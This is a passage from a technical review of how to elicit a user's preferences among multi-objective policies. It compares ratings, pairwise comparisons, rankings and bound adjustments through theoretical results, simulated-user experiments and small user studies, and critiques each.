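When answers are noisy, ratings do reveal differences within a group, but slowly. Suppose the robot's user gives a thumbs-up to policies above 5.5. B gets one 99.5% of the time and C 96.4% of the time. Telling them apart with 95% confidence takes around 200 ratings, assuming independent errors, but only 13 comparisons. With a threshold of 6.6, halfway between them, about 25 ratings would be enough. With the threshold at 5.5, D gets a thumbs-up only 42% of the time, so a few ratings are enough to identify it as weak. This suggests using ratings to discard poor options and comparisons to separate good ones.

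In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) built SCoRa, a model that learns from both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary option, whose utility it estimates along with those of the real options. They prove that raising an option's rating never lowers its estimated utility relative to that of the imaginary option, and that the effect of changing one answer stays within a fixed limit.

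They then simulated 100 options under a fixed budget. In one setting, a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating, and they chose questions at random and judged success by the ordinary correlation between estimated and true utilities. Mixing the formats did not help in this setting, and comparisons alone did slightly better than ratings alone or an equal split.

Mixing helped after they changed several conditions. They made comparisons take more effort, drew the true utilities from a distribution with a few extreme values, and gave the best options much more weight in the measure of success. They also collected all the ratings first, then used them to focus the comparisons on options that looked good. In the run with the largest gain, a comparison took eight times as much effort as a rating, both formats allowed only yes-or-no answers, and the budget was equivalent to 100,000 ratings.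 The weighted correlation was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mix. It made little difference whether comparisons took up 10% or 90% of the budget.

A designer working with one user would probably see smaller gains. Splitting that budget equally means 50,000 ratings, or 500 per option, and Fageot and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of the same item from the same person. The comparisons-only condition also compared random pairs because it had no ratings to guide the selection, so part of the gain may come from choosing better pairs rather than from mixing formats. The assumed effort per question is also debatable, since comparing paintings was faster than rating them in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*.

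Fageot and colleagues fix the split between formats in advance. Goldberger and Rudi decide after every answer whether to ask for a thumbs-up rating or a comparison, with the aim of selecting the best few options from a list. Their method sets a cutoff such that the expected number of options above it equals the number to select. An option on the provisional shortlist contributes a loss equal to the amount by which it can be expected to fall short of the cutoff, given the current uncertainty. An option off the shortlist contributes the amount by which it can be expected to exceed the cutoff. The method adds up these losses and asks the question with the highest value of

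(current loss − expected loss after the answer) / cost of the question.

Goldberger and Rudi prove that the total loss is an upper limit on the utility the designer can expect to lose by selecting the wrong options. An option contributes most to this loss when its estimated utility is uncertain and close to the cutoff. For example, once a few ratings have shown that D is poor, further questions about D are much less useful. Ratings are useful at the start, when all options look alike and a comparison might be between the two worst. Later, comparisons between the remaining candidates become more useful.

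The two formats also complement each other because comparisons link the estimates for different items. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat D, a later rating of B also changes the estimates for A, C and D.

Goldberger and Rudi report that their first version unfairly favoured ratings because a rating, unlike a comparison, carries information about the average level of the whole list. Learning the average makes every utility estimate more precise but does not help to choose between the options. They corrected the bias by letting the cutoff move with the options near it, so that the method gives no credit for learning the average.

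The rule favors questions whose answers help to choose later ones, which is of no use when few questions remain, so near the end the method switches to asking whichever question is expected to improve the final selection most. That simpler rule can get stuck if used from the beginning, because a single yes-or-no answer often cannot change the selection, and every question then appears worthless. Goldberger and Rudi choose the switching point by simulation. They prove that the expected loss under the main rule falls to zero as the number of questions allowed grows, and in simulations the combined method outperformed the few existing alternatives.

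Both methods can go beyond a fixed list of options. In SCoRa, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, so a designer could use the value vector as the features and obtain linear utility over objectives. The experiments did not go that far. In most of them, the options shared no features. In the run with the largest gain, the options belonged to five known clusters, so an answer about one option also gave information about others in its cluster.

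### Learning weights from comparisons of policies

With linear utility, the number of questions can depend on the number of objectives instead of the number of policies. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, prove that a nearly optimal policy for a user with d objectives takes on the order of

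d × log(d/ε)

comparisons. The user always prefers the better policy if the utilities differ by more than ε, and otherwise calls the two indistinguishable.

The method relies on a baseline policy, "do nothing", that scores zero on every objective. It computes the best policy for each objective separately and asks the user to compare them, which takes d − 1 questions. The winner becomes the benchmark. Without asking further questions, the method then picks more policies whose value vectors point in different directions. For each of these policies, it looks for the mixture of the benchmark and doing nothing that the user finds as good as that policy. This gives the ratio between the policy's utility and the benchmark's, and the ratios determine the weights.

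For the robot, the fastest of the original four policies is A and the safest is D. The user prefers A, which has a utility of 6.2 against 5.4. The next question is whether the user prefers D or a robot that runs A half the time and otherwise does nothing. The mixture is worth only 3.1, so the user picks D. At three quarters it is worth 4.65, and the user picks D again. At seven eighths it is worth 5.425, and a user who can't detect differences below 0.05 finds the two indistinguishable. The designers can now solve

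0.875 × (2 + 7w) = 9 − 6w,

which gives w = 0.598. Allowing for the user's tolerance, w lies between 0.594 and 0.602. Four questions have located the weight more precisely than any number of error-free comparisons among the four policies themselves could. Mixing with a zero baseline turns answers about order into a measurement of distance.

This efficiency depends on strong assumptions. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and the method cannot recover. The method also needs a baseline that scores zero on every objective, which may not exist, since a parked robot delivers nothing but is perfectly safe. The user must value a mixture at exactly the average of its parts, which someone who hates missed deliveries would not do. The guarantee also improves slowly with the user's precision. In one version of the method, the utility lost is at most of the order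 of d^(13/6) × ε^(1/3), so dividing ε by eight only halves the bound. Shao and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible.

Policies are also hard to show to people. A policy lists what to do in every state, and few people could judge a car's policy from thousands of entries such as "turn left". A single example of the policy in action, known as a trajectory, is easier to read but can mislead. A policy that produces good or bad trips at random may look better or worse than a consistently mediocre one, depending on which trip the user sees.

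Shao and colleagues therefore represent each policy by a small set of weighted trajectories. For example, one route to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours the other time, while the subway always takes an hour. The weighted average of the trajectories' returns equals the policy's value vector exactly. By Carathéodory's theorem, d + 1 trajectories are always enough for d objectives, so a user with two objectives needs to see at most three per policy. A random sample of trajectories would match the value vector only approximately and would often leave out rare events, such as crashes, that a safety-minded user may need to see.

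The weighted sets require no extra questions. For a user with linear utility, a set and the policy it represents have the same utility, so the answers and the bound stay the same. The sets do require more computation. A policy can produce an enormous number of trajectories, so the algorithm builds them one step at a time and cuts the set back to d + 1 after each step. Shao and colleagues argue that people will find the sets easier, but they don't test this with a user study.

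The sets also show people how much outcomes vary, which linear utility leaves out. The road to the airport takes 54 minutes on average and the subway 60, so a user who cares only about average travel time should take the road. Anyone with a flight to catch may well prefer the more predictable subway, and the system would then infer the wrong weights.

### Bits per question and bits per second

Larger questions can further reduce the number of answers needed. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee et al., 2026) compares three ways of teaching a system to separate positive words from negative ones. An annotator either labels one word, picks the most positive or most negative word from a set and labels it, or ranks the whole set and marks where the positive words end. The system represents each word by 301 numbers and estimates a weight for each number, just as a linear utility function weights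 objectives, so each answer also provides information about words the annotator has not seen.

They prove that the expected number of questions is at least

d × log₂(2M²/(πeε)) / (2 log₂N),

where d is the number of weights, each weight initially lies between −M and M, ε is the uncertainty allowed to remain per weight, and N is the number of possible answers. More weights require proportionally more questions, and a question with more possible answers can reduce the number. For a single label, N is 2. For picking and labelling one of n words it is 2n, and for ranking n words and marking the boundary it is (n + 1)!. With four words, the most that one answer can provide is 1, 3 and 6.9 bits respectively.

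Under this model, ranking a larger set of words gives at least as much information as ranking part of it, because the designer can ignore the extra words. The same isn't true of picking one word, because adding a word that always wins would make the answer predictable and therefore uninformative. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that larger sets also gave more bits when the task was to pick one word, but they chose the words in each set to be informative.

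More bits per question need not mean more bits per second. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore also choose the type of question and the size of the set by the information rate

R = expected information gain / expected cost of the answer.

They measured cost as time. From online participants' answers, they estimated that picking from n words takes 4.01 + 0.63n seconds and ranking them takes 4.41n − 0.32 seconds. Combining these times with the maximum number of bits gives an upper limit on the rate:

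| Words shown | Picking: bits | Picking: seconds | Picking: bits per second | Ranking: bits | Ranking: seconds | Ranking: bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 0.44 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 0.46 | 9.5 | 21.7 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 0.42 | 25.3 | 43.8 | 0.58 |

When people pick one word from a set, the time grows steadily with each extra word, but the information grows only logarithmically. Going from five words to ten adds one bit and more than three seconds. Enlarging a small set still increases the information per second, because it spreads the fixed four seconds over more information, but after a certain size this rate falls. For ranking, the number of possible orders grows so quickly that the information keeps up with the time. These amounts of information are upper limits, since real answers are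 noisy and provide fewer bits. With the information gains that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated, the rate for picking peaked at three words, while the rate for ranking was still rising at ten, the largest set they considered.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested learning with simulated annotators, who drew their answers from real people's scores for each word. To classify 75% of words correctly with sets of four, the system needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. Picking therefore needed 2.8 times fewer questions than labeling, and ranking 6.9 times fewer, close to the maximum of 3 and 6.9 bits that such answers can provide. At the estimated answer times, however, the labels would take about 95 minutes, the picks 51 and the rankings 55. Ranking thus saved no time over picking, even though the estimated rates were higher for ranking at every set size. The researchers report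 that choosing questions by information rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

The best format depends on how long each one takes to answer. Under different assumed answer times, the best question became a choice between two words. Policies also take much longer to read than words. If each policy took an extra 30 seconds to read, picking one of four would take about 126 seconds and ranking all four about 137, so a ranking would offer more than twice as many bits for only slightly more time.

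## Tests with simulated users

The results in the previous section describe idealised methods or worst cases. To test a complete system, researchers often replace the person with a simulated user, a program that answers the system's questions according to a utility function. Because the researchers wrote this function, they can calculate the reached utility, which is the true utility of the best policy found so far, after every question. They can also repeat a session a hundred times with different preferences, and compare formats without learning from one carrying over to the next.

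However, a simulated user does not get tired. Most simulations also assume equally large errors in every format, which favours formats that require more from the user on each screen. Some simulated users give the wrong answer with a fixed probability, but *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) criticises this as too simple, because real mistakes often depend on the difference in utility between the options. With a fixed error rate, the robot's user would confuse B with D as often as B with C.

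### Four formats on the same policies

Zintgraf and colleagues compared pairwise comparisons, full rankings, clustering and a mixed format called top-rank, in which the user orders the best few policies (three in their example) and puts the rest in one group. Their simulated user had five objectives and the utility function

u(v) = w₁f₁(v₁) + … + w₅f₅(v₅),

where the weights add up to 1 and each f is a rising curve scaled to run from 0 to 1. Some curves were cubic, and others climbed in up to ten steps, as for someone who cares mainly about passing certain thresholds. The function is more flexible than linear utility, but it still adds up separate contributions from each objective. It therefore leaves out the user who judges a policy by its worse score. Each run used a new random utility function and a new random Pareto front, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

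The system modelled this utility with a Gaussian process, which gives every value vector an estimated utility and a standard deviation for the uncertainty of that estimate. An answer about one policy also changes the estimates for policies with similar value vectors. After each query, the system updated the model by applying the probit formula to the pairs in the answer.

The system then chose one new policy to show by expected improvement, the average amount by which a policy would beat the best one so far, counting zero if it does not. For a policy with estimated utility μ and standard deviation s, this is

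(μ − u_best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (μ − u_best)/s,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose the best policy so far has a utility of 6.8. A candidate with an estimate of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected improvement of 0.006. A candidate with a lower estimate, 6.0, but a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.12, so the system would show that one.

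In the pairwise format, the user compared the new policy with the winner of the previous query. In the other formats, the user saw all the earlier policies and placed the new one among them. To simulate clustering, the researchers ran K-means, a standard grouping algorithm, on the noisy utilities. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, since there is no agreed account of how people group things.

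The simulated users judged utility on a scale from 0 to 1, with errors that had a standard deviation of either 0.01 or 0.1. When two policies differ by 0.1 in utility, a user almost never ranks them in the wrong order at the lower noise level, but does so 24% of the time at the higher one. Pairwise comparisons reached the lowest utility at both noise levels, and the gap was larger when noise was high. Full ranking generally did best, but its advantage over clustering and top-rank was not significant at high noise.

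### Telling the model that more is better

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested two ways of using the assumption that utility rises with every objective. One was a linear prior, an initial guess that all objectives count equally. For the robot, the starting utilities would be 6.5 for B and C, 6 for D and 5.5 for A. The other added virtual comparisons, which the user never sees. The system records that every policy it shows beats an imaginary one with the worst score on each objective and loses to another with the best score on each. For the robot, these imaginary policies would score (3, 2) and (9, 9).

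The linear prior and virtual comparisons both raised the utility reached at low noise, averaged over all formats. The linear prior helped most in the first few queries, because it steered the search towards promising policies. When it was kept throughout, performance eventually fell below that of a model that started with no guess. Virtual comparisons did not have this drawback, since they rely only on facts that are true of every simulated user. The best combination used the linear prior for the first five queries and virtual comparisons throughout.

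Pairwise comparisons still came last after these additions, so it is less likely that they did badly only because the model started with too little information.

### Did the format help, or the extra data?

Zintgraf and colleagues believe that rankings and clusters did better because they gave the system a better estimate of the whole utility function, which helped it choose the next policy. In two examples with two objectives, the pairwise model found a nearly optimal policy, but its estimates for the rest of the front remained uncertain, while the ranking model followed the true curve closely.

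A simpler explanation is that the system received more comparisons. On this point the paper gives two accounts. Where it introduces the formats, it puts the quantity of data from ranking and pairwise comparisons as equal, provided that the user does not rearrange earlier policies. Where it presents the results, it acknowledges that the pairwise format supplied the fewest comparisons. The difference depends on what happens to earlier answers. After ten queries the user has seen 11 policies, which gives these counts:

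| Format | Pairs in the tenth answer | Pairs in all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 1 | 10 |
| Full ranking | 10 | 55 |
| Top-rank, top three | 10 | 55 |
| Clustering, good and bad groups of about equal size | 30 | 125 |

The system kept the history of previous queries, so the right-hand column may be closer to what it used. The two formats supply equal amounts of data only if the system keeps the latest ranking and discards the others. Even if it skipped pairs it already had, ten error-free rankings would supply about 16 different pairs, assuming that new policies land at random places in the list. This is because a policy inserted between two neighbours creates two new pairs, and the old pair stays in the data.

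The simulated user also drew a new error for every policy in every query. If two policies differ by 0.1 and the noise is high, a single comparison is right 76% of the time, but if the two stay next to each other in nine successive rankings, the majority of the nine judgments is right 96% of the time. A real person would probably leave most of an already sorted list alone, so any early mistake would remain. In the pairwise format, a good policy that loses once by chance is normally not compared again. This difference could explain why the pairwise format suffered most from noise.

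Zintgraf and colleagues argue that extra comparisons cannot be the only explanation, because ranking and clustering also levelled off at a higher utility than the pairwise format. This argument is weak because the pairwise format always yields fewer comparisons and rarely compares a policy again after it loses, so more data could also produce a higher final level. The clustering results are better evidence for their view. Clustering supplies the most pairs by either count but did no better than ranking, so the number of pairs alone does not determine the result.

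*Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports a similar pattern. For the same number of queries, rankings did better than pairwise comparisons, and longer rankings did better still. This result has the same limitation, because a longer ranking contains more comparisons.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could hold the number of comparisons constant and change only which policies the user compares. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) does something close to this. Its method, LiRE, builds a ranked list entirely from pairwise answers. It compares each new item with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the right place. One hundred answers are enough to rank 26 items this way, which yields 325 pairs. With the usual approach of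 drawing separate pairs, 100 answers would cover 200 items but yield only 100 pairs.

The items were short clips of behaviour in simulated robotics tasks, and the user could also call two clips equal. With the same number of answers, LiRE trained better agents than existing methods on most tasks, even though it showed fewer clips. A wrong answer early in the search can put a clip in the wrong half of the list, and the mistake then affects all the pairs derived from the clip's position. Choi and colleagues nevertheless report that the method was robust to noise.

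Their result suggests that pairwise questions that link the policies together can provide much of the benefit of a ranking. Zintgraf and colleagues' pairwise format compared most policies only with the current winner, which is a poor way to learn about the rest of the front. Maintaining a ranking of 11 policies with LiRE's method would take a person up to 29 comparisons, not 10. Ranking therefore has a clear advantage when the number of policies shown is limited, but the simulations do not establish an advantage for the same amount of mental work.

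### Adjusting limits on the objectives

With the format that Chen and colleagues developed, as with a weight statement, the user answers questions about objectives instead of policies. In their system, Active-MoSH, the user sets two bounds on each objective. The hard bound is the worst acceptable value, and the soft bound is the value the user hopes to reach. In their radiation example, a clinician wants the treatment to cover more than 95% of the tumour and will not accept less than 90%.

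The system turns these limits into a utility for each objective. Coverage below 90% is unacceptable. Utility is 0 at 90% coverage and rises by 0.2 per percentage point to 1 at 95%, then by 0.05 for each point above that. The system combines the objectives by giving the most importance to the one with the largest weighted shortfall from its ideal value. This lets it represent a user who cares about the worse of two scores, which a linear utility cannot do.

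In each round, the user sees a set of Pareto-optimal policies and moves one bound on one objective. The system treats the new position as a noisy reading of the user's limit. It also infers a ranking of the policies on the screen, with those closest to the new bound first, and uses this ranking to update the weights with the Plackett–Luce model. This inference is questionable because a clinician who raises the minimum coverage from 90% to 92% may well prefer a plan with 97% coverage to one with 92%.

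To choose the policies for the next screen, the system first finds many that are good under plausible weights and bounds. It then selects a small set that contains a good option for each plausible set of weights. An extended version, Active-C-MoSH, also searches just beyond the current bounds and highlights policies that would improve another objective.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions against pairwise comparisons, full rankings, partial rankings of three policies, and random selection. They used two standard mathematical test problems, the design of a four-bar truss, and a real radiation case with two objectives. Over ten rounds, they measured the utility of the best policy shown so far as a share of the highest possible utility. In ten trials per problem, both versions often scored higher than all the alternatives.

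They also repeated two of the tests with effort based on the real users' answer times given earlier. A bound adjustment took 9.7 seconds and counted as about three pairwise comparisons. A full ranking counted as four and a partial ranking as five. The shares of the highest possible utility were as follows, with standard errors:

| Format | Truss | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds (Active-MoSH) | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
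| Bounds (Active-C-MoSH) | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Pairwise | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.10 |
| Full ranking | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.18 |
| Partial ranking | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.17 |

On the truss, pairwise comparisons did as well as Active-MoSH. On the radiation case, the differences were only about two standard errors for pairwise comparisons and one for the rankings, though they look large.

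The formats also differed in how the system chose which policies to show. For comparisons and rankings, it chose those expected to give the most information about the user's preferences. For bounds, it chose those likely to have high utility, which raises the score used to measure success. When Chen and colleagues chose policies by likely utility for every format on one of the mathematical problems, the comparison and ranking formats improved. Active-C-MoSH still did best, but part of its original lead had come from the choice of policies. The score also counts every policy shown, which puts pairwise comparisons at a disadvantage because they show only two at a time.

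A more serious problem is that the simulated user of the bounds format is given the answer. The program calculates the ideal point, which is the value vector of the best policy for that user, and uses it to move the bounds. If the point is outside the current bounds, the user relaxes the bound that excludes it by the widest margin. If it is inside, the user tightens the bound furthest from it. The simulated users of the other formats only say which of the displayed policies they prefer. A real clinician using bounds would have to discover what is achievable while adjusting them.

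For Active-C-MoSH, the program also lets simulated users move a bound 5% further in some rounds, on the assumption that suggestions make users more confident. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is hard to simulate and consider their user study the better test of it.

### Choosing which groups to compare

The groupwise simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues had three conditions, two of which were described earlier. In those two, the system chose what the simulated user compared, which was pairs in one condition and groups in the other. In the third, the simulated user chose the groups freely, as a person could with an overview of all the behaviours on the screen. Each condition had five runs per task.

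Agents trained by this third user finished with an average normalised reward 69% higher than agents trained on pairwise comparisons (p = 0.009). They had the higher average on all six tasks, though results varied widely between runs. In one task, teaching a simulated cheetah to run, the average reward was 1,269 with a standard deviation of 1,583. The third user supplied about 690 preference pairs, compared with about 1,200 from groups that the system chose. With equal numbers of pairs, the third user's average of 0.92 was still well above that of the other groupwise user (p < 0.001). It was also higher than the pairwise average of 0.58, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.08).

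The choice of behaviours to compare therefore mattered more than the number of pairs produced. Kompatscher and colleagues explain why using the example of a robot learning to walk. If the user only says that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still. The third user spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviours to the best, which gave the robot a reward for each stage of progress towards walking.

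But this user found the right groups by looking up their true rewards. A person would have to judge them by watching videos, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what free choice could achieve. Both groupwise users also benefited from the size of the groups, because they compared average rewards, and independent errors partly cancel out in an average. If two behaviours differ by one standard deviation of the error, a pairwise user picks the better one 76% of the time. A groupwise user would pick the better of two groups of eight 98% of the time if their averages differed by the same amount and each behaviour had an independent error. That assumes the user watches all 16 behaviours with equal care and averages them correctly.

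The researchers also found that extracting more pairs from an answer can do harm. Two groups of eight behaviours give 64 possible pairs, but training on all of them often left the agents stuck with mediocre behaviour. The researchers instead used eight pairs, enough for each behaviour to appear once.

### Different errors and costs for each format

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) assigns separate errors and costs to two query formats, the pairwise comparison and the indifference adjustment. In an indifference adjustment, the user changes one objective until two options seem equally good. For example, the robot's user would say that C needs one more point of safety to match B. If utility is linear and the user makes no errors, this answer gives 5 + 3w = 8 − 2w, so w = 0.6. The simulated adjustments had 20% more noise than the comparisons and cost 15% more. The cost figure is based on an experiment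 with roofing professionals.

The system had a budget of 500 units, which it could spend on questions or on evaluating new policies at five units each. Burnat compared a version that asked only for comparisons, one that asked only for adjustments, and QUIVER, which chose between questions and evaluations after each step. On the two harder test problems, the first two versions fell short of the best possible utility by the same average amount, 2.24 on one problem and 3.90 on the other. We can learn little about the formats from this tie, because both versions spent about 400 units on questions, which left enough for only about 20 evaluations. With so few policies to choose from, more precise knowledge of the user's weights could hardly improve the choice.

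QUIVER reduced the shortfalls to 2.14 and 2.82. Burnat attributes this to its ability to switch between formats, but QUIVER also asked only 36 questions, which left room for about 92 evaluations. With five runs per problem and a standard deviation of about 1.4 on the harder problem, the improvement there could also be due to chance.

Burnat then simulated fatigue by counting each adjustment as more effort than the last. At the highest setting, the 38th adjustment counted as 7.5 units instead of 1.15. On an easy problem, QUIVER cut the number of adjustments from 99 to 38 and the number of comparisons from 60 to 32, so the mix of formats changed little. The average shortfall rose from 0 to 0.14. The simulated user's answers stayed as accurate as before, but Burnat points out that a tired person may also make larger errors.

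## User studies of people choosing between tradeoffs

Real people make mistakes that simulated users aren't programmed to make, learn as they go, and prefer some interfaces to others. A few researchers have therefore asked people to choose among multi-objective options using several query formats. Most of these studies are small, and in the main ones participants role-played preferences that the researchers assigned to them.

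### Fifty job offers, one minute per format

Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Participants looked for the best of 50 job offers, which differed in salary, days per week of working from home and months of probation. Each participant judged the offers by the preferences of a fictional job seeker instead of their own. The researchers had written this persona's utility function as a formula and then put it into simple words for participants to read. Participants spent one minute on each query format (pairwise comparisons, ranking and clustering), in random order. Every format started with a pair of poor offers, and the system then added one offer per query, as in the simulations.

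After the same number of queries, participants reached similar average utility with all three formats, whereas simulated users had done worst with pairwise comparisons. One reason may be that real people probably leave most of a sorted list unchanged, so their rankings contain fewer new judgments than the simulated ones. Participants also answered more pairwise queries in their minute (about 15, against 8 to 10 in the other formats), so if utility was still rising at the end, pairwise comparisons led to higher utility in the same time.

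The list of offers was so short that any format would do reasonably well, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference between the formats. If the system had ignored every answer and added offers at random, a participant would have seen 14 new offers after 15 pairwise queries, and the best of them would on average have been about third best on the whole list. After nine ranking queries, the participant would have seen eight new offers, and the best of them would on average have been about fifth best.

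Some queries may not have involved a tradeoff. Zintgraf and colleagues generated the offers at random and do not mention removing dominated ones. If the three attributes were independent, one offer would be better on all three in about a quarter of random pairs. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when generating pairs of Sudoku explanations for users to compare. One explanation often dominated the other, so the answer was obvious. They then required the second explanation to beat the first on at least one objective, such as the number of facts it uses. Their full method produced better explanations than the standard one in a test with real users, but they tested only pairwise comparisons.

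Participants' opinions of the formats did not follow the utility they reached with them. When asked which format they would want in a decision-making tool, they put ranking first most often and last least often. They liked clustering least. This surprised Zintgraf and colleagues, who had expected clustering to be the easiest and most popular format because people only had to sort jobs into three categories. They have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that people liked ranking because it gave them more control and let them see earlier offers next to new ones.

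Most participants found the effort acceptable in every format, though slightly more of them said ranking took too much effort. Most also felt that the algorithm understood their preferences and suggested better jobs over time, most often with pairwise comparisons, perhaps because they saw more new suggestions per minute. How well people felt understood did not predict which format they liked best.

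### Two traffic experts in Amsterdam

In the Amsterdam traffic project, two experts from the municipality chose among the 75 undominated settings. The 11 objectives measured delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of road users. This time the participants used their own judgment and had no time limit. After each answer they could ask for another setting or stop if they were satisfied. Zintgraf and colleagues dropped clustering because it had performed poorly with job offers.

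| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking queries | 8 | 12 |
| Time on pairwise (min:s) | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Time on ranking (min:s) | 1:43 | 6:14 |
| Preferred format | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts needed far fewer ranking queries than pairwise comparisons before they were satisfied, but ranking did not save time overall. Across both experts, pairwise comparisons took 6 minutes 43 seconds in total and ranking took 7 minutes 57 seconds. The order of the formats made a much larger difference. The format each expert used first took 10 minutes 20 seconds in total, and the second took 4 minutes 20 seconds. Expert 2, who started with ranking, spent 31 seconds on each ranking query, while Expert 1, who started with pairwise comparisons, spent 13. People presumably need time to make sense of 11 numbers per setting,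 whichever format they begin with. They may also remember good settings from the first session and stop sooner in the second.

The two experts found the same setting by ranking but different settings by pairwise comparison. So at least one of them chose different settings in the two formats within a few minutes, presumably with unchanged preferences. If the experts shared the municipality's priorities, their agreement suggests that ranking was more reliable. But if their priorities differed, the best settings for them might differ too, and both may have stopped at the same acceptable compromise after seeing about ten settings. The researchers could have checked by asking each expert to compare the two final settings side by side, but they do not report doing so.

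### Magazine covers with a target tradeoff

Chen and colleagues tested the bounds format of Active-C-MoSH against pairwise comparisons, full rankings and partial rankings of the top three. They recruited 21 Mechanical Turk workers to choose cover pictures for educational magazines from AI-generated images of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama. The objectives were realism and colour vividness, and the interface displayed both scores under each image. A written brief described what the magazine wanted. For example, a history journal wanted an authentic photograph, which the researchers translated into scores out of 100 of about 90 for realism and about 5 for vividness. A magazine for teenagers wanted roughly the opposite, and a third kind wanted a balance.

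Each worker used all four formats in random order, with a different brief for each. Workers gave feedback until they felt they had found a suitable image, then picked their favourite from everything they had seen. Afterwards they said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that each format took a lot of mental effort, let them express their preferences fully and led to results they could trust to be optimal. The averages were as follows:

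| Format | Mental effort | Expressiveness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Partial ranking | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Pairwise | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 |

The formats come in the same order in all three columns: the more effort a format took, the better people thought it expressed their preferences and the more they trusted the result. Formats that require more detail may serve people better, but people may also trust a result more because they worked for it. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap in expressiveness between bounds and partial ranking was not quite significant (p = 0.06), although Chen and colleagues describe it as significant.

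Full ranking was the favourite with job offers but came last for expressiveness and trust with magazine covers. The two ranking interfaces were very different. With job offers, people kept one list and sorted each new offer into it. With magazine covers, they saw a new set of images in each round and typed an order such as "3, 1, 4, 2, 5". If people liked ranking because it gave them control and let them see earlier options, as Zintgraf and colleagues suggest, the magazine-cover version lacked much of that appeal. Generalising from either result to all forms of ranking is therefore risky.

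Chen and colleagues measured performance as the utility reached after the second round, divided by the highest possible utility. Bounds did better than pairwise comparisons and full ranking (p = 0.05 for both), but the difference from partial ranking was not significant (p = 0.07). The tests were one-sided, checking only whether bounds did better. Two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values.

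The bounds format also started with an advantage. In the first round, its sliders were set to the researchers' guess, based on the brief, and workers could move as many of them as they liked. Users of the other formats got no comparable hint. The effort per round differed between formats too. At the average times reported earlier, a pairwise user could answer about seven questions in the time it takes to adjust two bounds, but by the second round that user had seen at most four images.

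Chen and colleagues also estimated people's confidence from when they stopped. They divided the number of the round in which a good image first appeared by the total number of rounds. A value near 1 means that the worker stopped soon after seeing a good image, which the researchers interpret as confidence. But slow progress also raises the score. A worker who stops one round after first seeing a good image scores 0.8 if that image appeared in round 4, but only 0.5 if it appeared in round 1.

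The formats did not differ significantly on this measure in the main study. In a follow-up, workers used bounds four times in a row and averaged 0.82 on the last attempt, significantly higher than the other formats (p < 0.04). But Chen and colleagues did not give users of the other formats the same practice. A fairer comparison is between bounds with suggestions from just outside the current limits, which averaged 0.80, and bounds without them, which averaged 0.62 (p = 0.04).

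### One expert and three cancer patients

In their most realistic test, Chen and colleagues asked a medical expert to plan radiation treatment for three past patients with cervical cancer. The expert had 30 minutes to balance the dose to the tumour against the dose to five healthy regions, including the bladder, rectum and bowel. Manual planning usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The aim was to match the plan clinicians had approved for each patient. Chen and colleagues scaled each objective so that higher was better, divided it by the value in the approved plan and averaged the six results. A score of 1 means the plan was, on average, as good as the approved one.

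With bounds, the expert scored 1.11 on average, compared with 0.82 for full ranking and 0.80 for both partial ranking and pairwise comparisons. For one patient, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder 457.8 centigray. Using bounds, the expert found a plan that was better on both, with 96.0% and 436.2 centigray. The best plan the expert found with pairwise comparisons gave the bladder 556.3 centigray and covered 89.0% of the tumour, below the 90% minimum that Chen and colleagues give as an example of a hard bound.

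This gap is much larger than any in the other studies, probably because clinicians already know the dose limits for each organ and can enter them directly as bounds. In a pairwise comparison, they can only say which of two plans is better, even if both are unacceptable, and the system has to infer the limits from their answers. The result supports giving specialists a way to state limits they already know, but a user who does not yet know what is acceptable might gain less from it.

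The reported errors of 0.01 to 0.02 measure variation between three patients, so they don't show how well another clinician would have done. The expert also worked on the same patients with every format, so experience from one attempt could have helped in the next. The score weights every objective equally, although a clinician might accept less protection for one organ to protect another.

### Acting on someone else's preferences

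When a study assigns preferences to participants, the researchers can calculate how good each choice was, as they can with simulated users. But participants must also work out from a text what the fictional person would want. If a participant picks a poor job, the cause may be the query format, or the participant may have understood the persona differently from the researchers.

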